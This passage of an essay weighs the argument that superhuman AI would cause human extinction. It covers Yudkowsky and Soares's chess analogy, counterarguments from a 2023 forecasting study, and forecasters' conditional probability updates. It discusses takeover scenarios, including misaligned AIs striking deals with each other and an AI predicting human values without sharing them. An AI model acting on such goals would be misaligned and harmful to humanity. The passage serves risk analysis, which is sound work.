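Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easy to predict, although nobody can foresee the route to it. In their example, a beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict the result. Their argument is the most confident form of the weak inside view of 2008. The chess example supports it less than it seems to, because people are sure the program will win partly because it has won thousands of games. Plato could have made the same point in Yudkowsky's own dialogue.

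The strongest argument against the concerned forecasters' position came from one of them, a participant under the name Stella, when Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in their 2023 study for the best arguments against their own views. Stella said most stories of extinction assume an AI much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. If progress is smooth, the most capable system will have many rivals that are nearly as capable, and these may have reasons to uphold existing laws and institutions. Christiano's expectation of gradual progress supports this argument. Sceptics added that AI learns from human writing and may pick up human values with it, an opportunity that creatures shaped by evolution never had.

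These replies lower the probability without removing the mechanism. Rival AIs protect people only if some of them care about people or need them, and two AIs that do neither could make a deal. An AI can learn to predict human values in detail without sharing them. The replies do undermine the certainty in the book's title, because each depends on a fact about future systems that we can't learn from evolution or chess.

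The 2023 participants did record what would change their forecasts. If an AI autonomously swayed a democratic election by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.5%. If most people who had studied the alignment problem carefully agreed by 2030 on a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 2%. Both groups gave such agreement a 5% chance, and the sceptics said it would not change their forecast.
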